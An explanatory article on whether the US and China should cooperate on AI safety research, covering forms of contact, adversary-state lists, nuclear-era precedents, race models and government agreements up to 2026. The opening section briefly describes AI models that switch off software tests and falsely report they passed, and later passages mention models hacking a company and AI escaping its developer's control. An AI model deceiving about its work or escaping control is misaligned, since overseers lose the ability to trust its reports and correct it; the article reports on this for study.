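# Cooperating with adversary states on AI safety research, and the limits set by national security

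## What counts as cooperating with an adversary state on AI safety?

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Scientists in many countries do this work, often together. Some of these countries treat one another as hostile, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether joint research between such countries should continue and how extensive it should be. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, and less often about Russia, Iran and North Korea.

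AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Some researchers test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They ask it the questions that someone trying to make a nerve agent or a pathogen would need answered, have specialists grade the replies, and compare them with what the same person could find without the model. This is one kind of evaluation, the term for any test of what a model can do or tends to do. Other researchers study why models deceive, such as when a system working on a piece of software reports that all the tests passed after switching them off. They set up situations in which the model benefits from giving a false answer, then look for differences inside the model between its true and false replies. Security engineers protect a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, against theft. A thief with a copy of the parameters can run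 the model anywhere and remove its safeguards.

These projects differ widely in how risky they are to share with a rival. A method for detecting deception can probably be published in a journal without much harm. A good set of weapons questions comes close to listing the steps where amateurs fail, and a full account of how a company guards its models' parameters would help someone steal them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some safety methods also improve what a model can do, a side effect known as a capability externality. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards the answers they prefer, making it both better behaved and a better product.

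People use "cooperation" for anything from signing a communiqué to sharing a laboratory, which is one reason the debate gets confused. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on aims, then pursue them separately. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent to guide the design and use of AI, but set up no joint effort to act on it. Collaboration means doing the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a testing exercise together. Cooperation therefore includes both a paper written jointly by researchers in Beijing and Boston and the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human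 control.

Scholars do not agree on these terms, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but distinguishing coordination from collaboration is useful because the two expose different things. Coordination requires a government to disclose some of its intentions, while collaboration brings together people, code and data from both sides.

### The ladder of contact

Contact between rival states' scientists and officials comes in rough steps, from reading each other's papers up to agreements between governments.

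| Form of contact | Who takes part | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Any researcher; nobody has to meet | Whatever the authors chose to print |
| Co-authorship | University and company researchers | Unfinished ideas, code, data, and how the partner works |
| Track 2 meetings | Experts who do not speak for their governments | What the other side's experts fear, and what they might accept |
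| Expert panels | Scientists whom governments or international bodies appoint | How the others read evidence that is mostly public |
| Joint testing | Government institutes, sometimes with companies | Test questions, methods, and the weak points of a model |
| Government agreements | Ministers and officials | Stated intentions; technical detail only if the deal includes checks |

Entries lower in the table carry more political weight, but they do not necessarily disclose more. Two presidents made the 2024 nuclear agreement, and it revealed nothing about either side's models. Much more junior officials can arrange a joint test of a dangerous ability, which may reveal a great deal about the models.

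*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, is the joint work of the US and British government institutes that test AI models. They tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can carry out cyberattacks. One benchmark gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often the model turns it into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers were allies, and the Chinese model was only the object of the test. If a Chinese institute had taken part, it could have learned which attacks the British and Americans measure, how they measure them, and how well American models perform.

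Published work lies at the other extreme. Anyone can read it, so a government that wants to keep it from a rival has to keep it from everybody. The same holds for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and releasing one gives a rival much more than a paper does. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an example that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council in September 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his team turned to closed American models for help with the defence, the models' safeguards blocked them, so the team fought the attack with an open model from China, which they could use without negotiating with anyone.

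Much of the exchange between the two countries has happened through co-authorship. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner. However, their counts leave out 2023 and 2024, and most AI safety research is written by Americans without foreign co-authors. Co-authors also learn things that are never published, such as which approaches failed and who in the other laboratory is good at what. Access to this unpublished knowledge is a large part of co-authorship's appeal to scientists, and it is also what worries security officials.

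Track 2 meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue consensus statements, are safer but weaker because participants reveal little by talking and cannot make promises on behalf of their governments. Expert panels, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chaired, are somewhat closer to government decision-makers. Talks between governments are called track 1. American and Chinese officials held such talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and again in September 2026, when the United States proposed an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system.

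### What makes a state an adversary

American law has a definition, with a narrow purpose. The Secretary of Commerce may designate a foreign government or person as a "foreign adversary" for "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" significantly adverse to US national security or to the safety of Americans. In the government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* had six entries as of 7 August 2026:

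- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, as Global News' *U.S. lifts sanctions on Venezuela's acting president after Maduro capture* reports, but the entry was still on the list seven months later. The list is therefore a legal instrument and an imperfect guide to whom the US government fears at a given moment. The Secretary can change it without notice or public comment.

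The designation applies only to the executive order and rules it serves, which deal with foreign technology in American information and communications systems. Other laws have their own lists. The research-funding statute in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19237* applies the term "foreign country of concern" to China, North Korea, Russia, Iran and any other country that the Secretary of State adds. A defence procurement law on printed circuit boards, in the text on GovInfo, lists the same four as "covered nations". The data-security rule in eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* lists those four plus Cuba and Venezuela. All of these lists include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in the debate about AI, "adversary state" nearly always means one of them. "Rival" is broader and covers any strategic competitor.

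These lists do not make a scientist an adversary because of her citizenship. How the label affects her, or a university that wants to work with her, depends on the particular rule. The label does not end diplomacy either. President Donald Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House in September 2026.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the stricter tier of its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which requires people to register if they carry out certain activities in the UK at the direction of a specified foreign power. That tier covers Russia and Iran. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in March that the government was considering adding selected Chinese state-linked bodies, rather than China as a whole. The European Union is even more reluctant to give China a single label. Its 2019 strategy paper described the country as a partner, an economic competitor and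 a "systemic rival", depending on the subject.

China publishes no comparable list of adversary states. Its laws allow ministries to blacklist particular foreign companies and individuals, while its official statements object to hostile language. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China also has a practical reason to object, since it is the main target of the controls that the word "adversary" helps to justify.

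### The United States and China in late 2026

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability at the time), so there is little frontier safety work to share with them, and few people have studied what sharing it would involve. China has many such developers. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and ranked China first in publications. The United States and China have also done research together for decades. Microsoft opened its Asian research laboratory in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field by making much deeper neural networks practical to train. Lessons from cooperation between the United States and China may not apply to the other three states, because two large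 scientific powers with heavy trade between them have things to offer each other, and to lose, that the United States and North Korea do not.

At the end of 2026 the United States has the strongest models and far more computing power, while China leads in open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI, using data up to about the start of 2026, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. Stanford's index put the performance gap at only 2.7%, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a few points on a benchmark can represent months when models improve quickly. In October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it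 to become the world's top open-weight model once Moonshot released the parameters, promised for 4 November. China is further behind in hardware. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than the American company Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. US export controls explain part of the shortfall, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended them to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's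 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag between Chinese and American models could grow to as much as nine months, whereas Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stresses that three American frontier companies face dozens of strong Chinese ones.

The argument for sharing safety knowledge is that a model can do harm far from the laboratory that built it, for example by helping a terrorist make a pathogen or by escaping its developer's control. Americans could be harmed by a Chinese model whose developer lacked a safety method that an American company had kept to itself. But if AI decides military and economic strength, whatever makes a rival's systems more dependable also makes them more useful to its army. Joint work can also leak secrets or give the rival access to sensitive systems. Trump has repeatedly said that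 the nation that leads in AI "wins". In September, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing. Both positions reflect some self-interest, since the side that is behind generally has more to gain from sharing.

Many people accept both arguments. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to slow China down and also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", where pacing means a coordinated limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and call for cooperation with China on safety. These positions are consistent if the knowledge that prevents accidents can be separated from the knowledge that confers an advantage, and how far it can be separated is partly a technical question. A short American lead gives reasons both for and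 against cooperation. If Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind, their systems will soon have the dangers that American ones have today, and they will need the safety methods by then, but a lead that short is also easy to lose through a leak.

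## Why would a state help its rival make a dangerous technology safer?

A rival's accident can hurt the state that leads in a technology. Pathogens and fallout cross borders, and a missile launched by mistake can start a war. Bucknall and colleagues give several such reasons for rivals to cooperate. No government can stop certain harms alone, such as money laundering through cryptocurrency, which American and Chinese authorities have agreed to fight together. Armed rivals also fear that a misread signal will lead to a war neither wants. The Open Skies Treaty addressed that fear by letting its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that they had to guess less about one another's military activity.

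Rivals sometimes cooperate to share costs. The United States and Russia run the International Space Station together, and several rival powers are building the ITER fusion reactor. Saving money is probably a weak motive in AI safety, because the large American and Chinese developers can pay for their own research. Pooling expertise is a more plausible motive. A researcher who spent two years finding out that a method fails could save a foreign colleague from repeating the work by sharing the result.

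Some officials who have no particular wish to help a rival still favour contact because they learn from it. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports the view of Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said Washington learns from talks where China is going with AI and what has failed there, and that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

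### A lock for the other side's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code, which its crew would receive only in a crisis. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American warheads in Europe, where they guarded against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone. They did not secure Soviet weapons, so a Soviet officer who fired without orders could still have started a nuclear war.

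American officials therefore told Moscow about the locks. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech to an arms control symposium in Michigan in December 1962. The Soviet Union got the idea and the basic design. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon, so the United States could keep the workings of its warheads secret.

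In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the success of such transfers depends in large part on how complex the safety technology is. Competent engineers can build a simple device from a general description, so the leader only has to share the idea. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside someone who already has it. Passing that on takes long contact between the two sides' specialists, and the more detail they discuss, the more likely they are to reveal something about the weapon itself. Transfers of complex technology therefore tend to succeed only where the scientists already know and trust one another.

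The later record fits this theory fairly well. By the 1990s American locks were far more intricate and were built deep into the warhead's electronics, and the United States declined to share them with China, whose weapons scientists had much thinner ties to the American laboratories than the Russians had. But politics also differed between the two cases, and with so few transfers to compare, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of complexity from the effect of general hostility. It is also hard to say how much safer the 1962 disclosure made anyone, because Soviet leaders kept tight political control over their warheads and had their own reasons to want locks. The disclosure is better evidence that a state can share a safety idea at little risk to itself than that sharing the idea improves safety.

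RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI cautiously. It accepts that the United States may want its competitors to be safer out of self-interest, and that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But technical help might also advance Chinese capabilities, so it suggests that joint work on risk management protocols or incident reporting may be less risky.

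### From Pugwash to the Nevada desert

Ding's theory raises the question of how scientists from hostile states come to trust each other. During the Cold War, some of that trust came from the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the first one met in July 1957. Its 22 participants included Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. They came as individuals, exchanged arguments and proposals, and had no authority to disclose weapons data. At a meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed automatic seismometers, known as "black boxes", on each other's territory to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea within months, offering that December to accept three. But the governments still disagreed about inspections, because the United States wanted more of them on Soviet soil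 than he would allow. They gave up on policing underground explosions and in 1963 signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere else.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to measure an explosion. Soviet scientists relied on seismometers, which can detect a blast from thousands of miles away. The American government said these readings could be wrong by as much as 100% and preferred a system called CORRTEX. Technicians run a cable down a hole a few yards from the bomb. The shock wave destroys the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The method is accurate, but it puts foreign technicians next to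 a live nuclear device.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested both methods on two explosions, one in Nevada in August and the other at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Each side measured both explosions. The United States was fairly open about its aim. In a statement on the day of the first test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the Reagan administration said it hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

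According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, each side gave the other seismic, geological and size data on five of its own past tests, along with rock samples from its test site. "We have never seen Soviet yields before," said Troy Wade, the official in charge of the American weapons complex. With those figures, American scientists could correct their long-distance estimates of other Soviet tests.

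Both sides withheld the design of their bombs, and a 105-page agreement governed nearly everything else. In Nevada, 45 Soviet personnel lived in a government settlement at the edge of the site. Americans needed an invitation to go inside the orange fence around the Soviet trailers, and signs near the cables to the bomb warned of deadly force. Each side could search the other's belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors searched crates packed by an American official and two contractors and found tools, wire, soil and rock. The State Department called the incident a misunderstanding and did not send the three men back.

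The experiment cost $25 million, and the treaty it supported came into force in 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with making ratification possible, but also describes the project as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. By then the treaty had gone unratified for eleven years. The scientists could solve the measurement problem once their leaders wanted a solution, but they probably could not have done so in 1980.

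### The laboratories after the Soviet collapse

Some of the weapons scientists wanted to do joint research as well as inspections. In an interview with Los Alamos National Laboratory, Siegfried Hecker, who directed the weapons laboratory at the time, recalls a dinner after one of the tests. A Russian scientist sitting near him seemed unimpressed by their success and said that in future they should do joint science. Soviet scientists had been approaching the American laboratories since the late 1980s, long before the US government was ready, according to *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC).

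After the Soviet Union broke up, a deliberate attack became less likely, but Russia had an enormous stock of nuclear material, and the people who guarded it and knew how to use it often went unpaid. A stolen bomb could have exploded in any country. From 1992, American and Russian laboratories worked together directly, first on basic physics and then on warhead safety and the protection of nuclear material. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes a workshop in 2000 in Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos, on how to take warheads apart safely. The United States spent more than a billion dollars on protecting and accounting for Russian nuclear material.

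Both sides kept weapons designs out of these exchanges. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume history that Hecker edited, a participant in the work on warhead safety judged the subject "important and not too sensitive". Hecker writes in his *Epilogue* that no weapon was stolen, sold or diverted, that little material or expertise leaked, and that neither side compromised its secrets. He calls the state of the Russian nuclear complex in the 1990s the most dangerous situation in nuclear history, and thinks that leaving Russia to deal with it alone would have been a serious mistake.

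Hecker helped to run the programme, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and nobody can know how the 1990s would have gone without American help. Russian officials and guards also had strong reasons to prevent theft. Still, the outcome was much better than many Western experts had feared, and the programme paid for specific things, such as fences and inventories, that make theft harder. It depended on the consent of both governments. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, neither would authorise meetings between their weapons scientists. Washington was still willing to work on security but not on science or nuclear energy, and Moscow wanted to work only on those two.

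### A harder precedent in China

The Chinese case gives critics of cooperation more evidence. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Hecker describes the exchanges that followed Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972. At a reception in Washington in January 1979, Harold Agnew, who then ran Los Alamos, had dinner with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang and told him that his interest was "defense science". Agnew did not realise that the physicist, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. The dinner led to an invitation to China, and Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, because American scientists needed to know how the ground there carried shock waves.

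Each side learned something useful about the other's weapons programme. Hecker believes the arrangement was worth it. American help gave China a modern system for regulating nuclear power and better protection of its nuclear material. He rejects the common American view that China built its arsenal mainly by copying and theft. His best evidence is that China exploded a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before any of these visits.

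That does not settle what happened afterwards. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing design information about several modern American warheads, an accusation that concerns later weapons. Hecker himself notes that China is moving towards near-parity with the United States and Russia in nuclear arms. Someone who accepts his facts can still conclude that the United States was too generous to a future rival. Nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without the contact, so neither reading disproves the other. Official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security has since broken down, though NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, brought experts from both sides together near Beijing in July.

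### The leader's calculation

The dispute over China is at bottom about the sizes of three quantities. A leading state that considers only its own interest should share a safety method if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ is the chance that the rival has a serious accident without the method, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the harm that such an accident would do to the leader, and C is what the leader loses through any capability it passes on.

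The following numbers are invented. Suppose the leader has a method for keeping AI agents under their operators' control, and estimates that sharing it would cut the rival's chance of a serious accident over five years from 4% to 3%. An accident would cost the leader $500 billion, so sharing would save it an expected $5 billion. Sharing would also make the rival more capable, which would cost the leader $2 billion. Because the expected saving is larger than this cost, the leader should share.

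With these figures, sharing stops being worthwhile if any one of the three quantities is worse than estimated by a factor of more than two and a half. The fall in the chance of an accident is the most likely to be that far off, because it is the product of several guesses. If the method would prevent half of the rival's accidents, it would cut the chance from 4% to 2%, but with only an even chance that the rival will use it and would not have found it alone, the fall is one percentage point. If the rival's own researchers are very likely to find the method in time, and the even chance drops to one in ten, the fall shrinks to 0.2 points and sharing saves only $1 billion, which is too little to make it worthwhile.

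People who believe an AI accident could kill most of humanity will object that $500 billion is absurdly low. If H is high enough, almost any real fall in the chance of an accident justifies sharing. But they then need to be confident that sharing would reduce that chance, since a small rise would matter just as much. The formula also leaves out what the leader may get in return, such as the insight Chu describes or the working relationships that made later cooperation with Russia easier. Its largest simplification is to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. A rival that has a safer system, or knows more about the leader, may decide to run different risks.

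### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then works out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

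In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does making capability count for more relative to corner-cutting. The effect of information is more surprising. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the middle column, enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so capability counts for more than cutting corners. In the last column, enmity is 0.5 and capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5.

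| What each team knows | Fierce rivalry, skill matters more | Milder rivalry, skill matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. When they know both, the leader can see exactly how close the other team is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the lead is tiny. A team that knows only its own capability has a strong reason to take risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. But the last column shows that full information can be safer than private information when rivalry is milder and skill counts for little, as the paper notes.

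This result is easy to misapply to safety cooperation, because the information in the model is about capability. A developer can publish a method for detecting deception without revealing to a rival how strong its newest system is, whereas a joint test of that system might reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity, and they note that secrecy can hinder trust. American and Chinese developers also already know a good deal about each other from published benchmark scores and from models that anyone can use, so joint safety work probably adds less danger than a comparison between total ignorance and full knowledge suggests.

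The finding also depends on two assumptions, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes. The first is that the highest score always wins. The paper adds luck by setting the probability that state *i* beats state *j* to e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)), where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 10. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains too little to justify the risk, and the race is safe whatever the states know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous condition, because states that are far apart don't know it and keep competing when they could have relaxed. Full information becomes the most dangerous only when small leads almost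 guarantee victory.

Ignorance of a rival's progress can do harm. The Americans pressed ahead with the Manhattan Project partly because they did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the total risk goes up. AI is closer to this case, because a company in second place can still release a dangerous model. In *Information in risky technology races*, a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities seems to help at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. How decisive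 the AI race is remains disputed, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less computing power, which suggests that luck and ingenuity still matter a good deal.

### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. Two states learn about a weapon over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state may deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers it by a smaller amount, which again depends on enmity. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without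 any risk.

Making the strongest version safer lowers the chance that each deployment ends in disaster, but it may also lead states that had been holding back to deploy, an effect known as risk compensation. In one worked example, enmity is low, one state is ahead, and the two play in the least dangerous way they could. If deploying the strongest version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state deploys anything until the one behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their strongest version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although cutting it to almost nothing would make everyone safer.

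Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly worthwhile between bitter enemies, since they are likely to deploy their strongest weapons anyway. Between milder rivals, a small improvement in safety may do harm, so the paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait until they have a large one to share. Its example is fully autonomous robotic weapons, which major militaries have refrained from using for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance in safety could persuade governments to use them while serious dangers remain.

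How far this applies to AI depends on whether danger is keeping a system off the market. Companies release ordinary chatbots anyway, so making those safer is a clear gain. But if a developer is holding back a model because it is too good at cyberattacks, better safeguards may allow its release. In the leader's calculation, p₁ therefore has to be the rival's chance of an accident after the rival has changed its plans, and for some systems that could be higher than p₀.

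In the same model, a state that is behind will gamble on technology it barely understands if losing would be very damaging and it still has a reasonable chance of winning. The leader can then reduce the risk to both states by helping its rival catch up. When enmity is lower, or the laggard has little chance of winning, a wide gap is safer. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race also chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to how their opponent had just behaved. A game is weak evidence about how ministries and companies behave, but the result suggests that the laggard's temptation to take risks is not only a product of the model's mathematics.

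Racing may also make cooperation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build superintelligence would promote secrecy, take time and money away from safety research, and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on that research. If so, governments are most likely to refuse each other help when both are taking the greatest risks.

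### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nuclear precedents apply to AI in some respects. An accident in one country can harm another, the leading country can sometimes share a safety idea without sharing the technology around it, and experts who already know one another can cooperate in ways that strangers cannot. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, finds that scholars value the comparison because nuclear weapons also forced states to rethink their strategy in the face of a global risk. The review also notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons in being a general-purpose technology. Hospitals and banks use it as well as armies, so a government cannot treat all of it as a weapon.

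AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Kennedy could order locks for American warheads because the government owned them, but private companies build the leading AI models. A company that shares a safety method with a competitor bears the full commercial cost, while most of the harm from a foreign accident would fall on other people. It may therefore keep back a method that its own government would gladly give away. Companies and academics also publish a great deal without asking any government, so a safety method may already be public before officials decide whether to share it.

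Software is also easy to copy. Someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has a working weapon, without needing the uranium and factory required to build a nuclear bomb from stolen plans. A leak during joint work on AI could therefore do far more harm than the loss of a few rock samples from Semipalatinsk. Easy copying also strengthens the case for sharing, because a safety tool in the form of code can reach developers around the world within hours, while the Russian programme needed years of visits. But Ding's point about tacit knowledge still applies, since a laboratory that downloads a tool may lack the experience to use it on its largest models.

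The most awkward difference is that some AI safety methods also make the technology more capable. A method that keeps an AI agent reliably on task over a long job would be valuable to any army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger. For a method like that, C could be many times the $2 billion in the example, and a state might reasonably keep the method to itself even if it were sure its rival would use it.

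## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to let only people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warnings. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a wider understanding on AI in war, but the Chinese account of the same meeting does not include it. Nothing the two governments have published about AI obliges either to share safety methods with the other or to do joint research.

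### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China first agreed on frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023 at a summit in Britain. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international network of safety research. But the declaration set no deadline, provided no money, and left each government to write its own rules.

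Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw Britain's invitation to China, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. A Chinese vice-minister spoke on the first day and China signed the declaration, but on the second day Sunak gathered a smaller group of governments, without China, to agree with the leading companies on testing models before release. For the next three years, Western governments discussed principles with China but limited cooperation on testing to allies.

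Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts to meet political and foreign policy officials.

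Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a slightly different account, in which China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies also took part in supporting roles. By this account, China treated the meeting as another way to steady the relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with the United States, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

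The two governments agreed more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding.

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not stop either army from using AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, although a false alarm from such a system could push a leader towards using nuclear weapons. It also provides no way to check that either country is complying. Even so, Asia Society, writing before the autumn of 2026, counted it as the only concrete understanding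 on AI that the two countries had reached. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results of the whole round of talks as "modest", which seems fair.

### The pause, and what ended it

Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and let the Geneva talks lapse. A Biden-era official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming team to continue them, but found its attitude "far more laissez-faire". The State Department post that had helped to run the talks also disappeared. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States refused to.

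The same article attributes the change of mind in the spring of 2026 to Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic that alarmed both governments. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI, like those the two governments already have in other fields. Mythos also helps explain why the Treasury became involved. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their software, and that he expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI.

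Accounts differ on what the Beijing summit settled. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the two presidents agreed to launch talks between their governments. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the presidents discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts probably describe an agreement in principle with no date or format.

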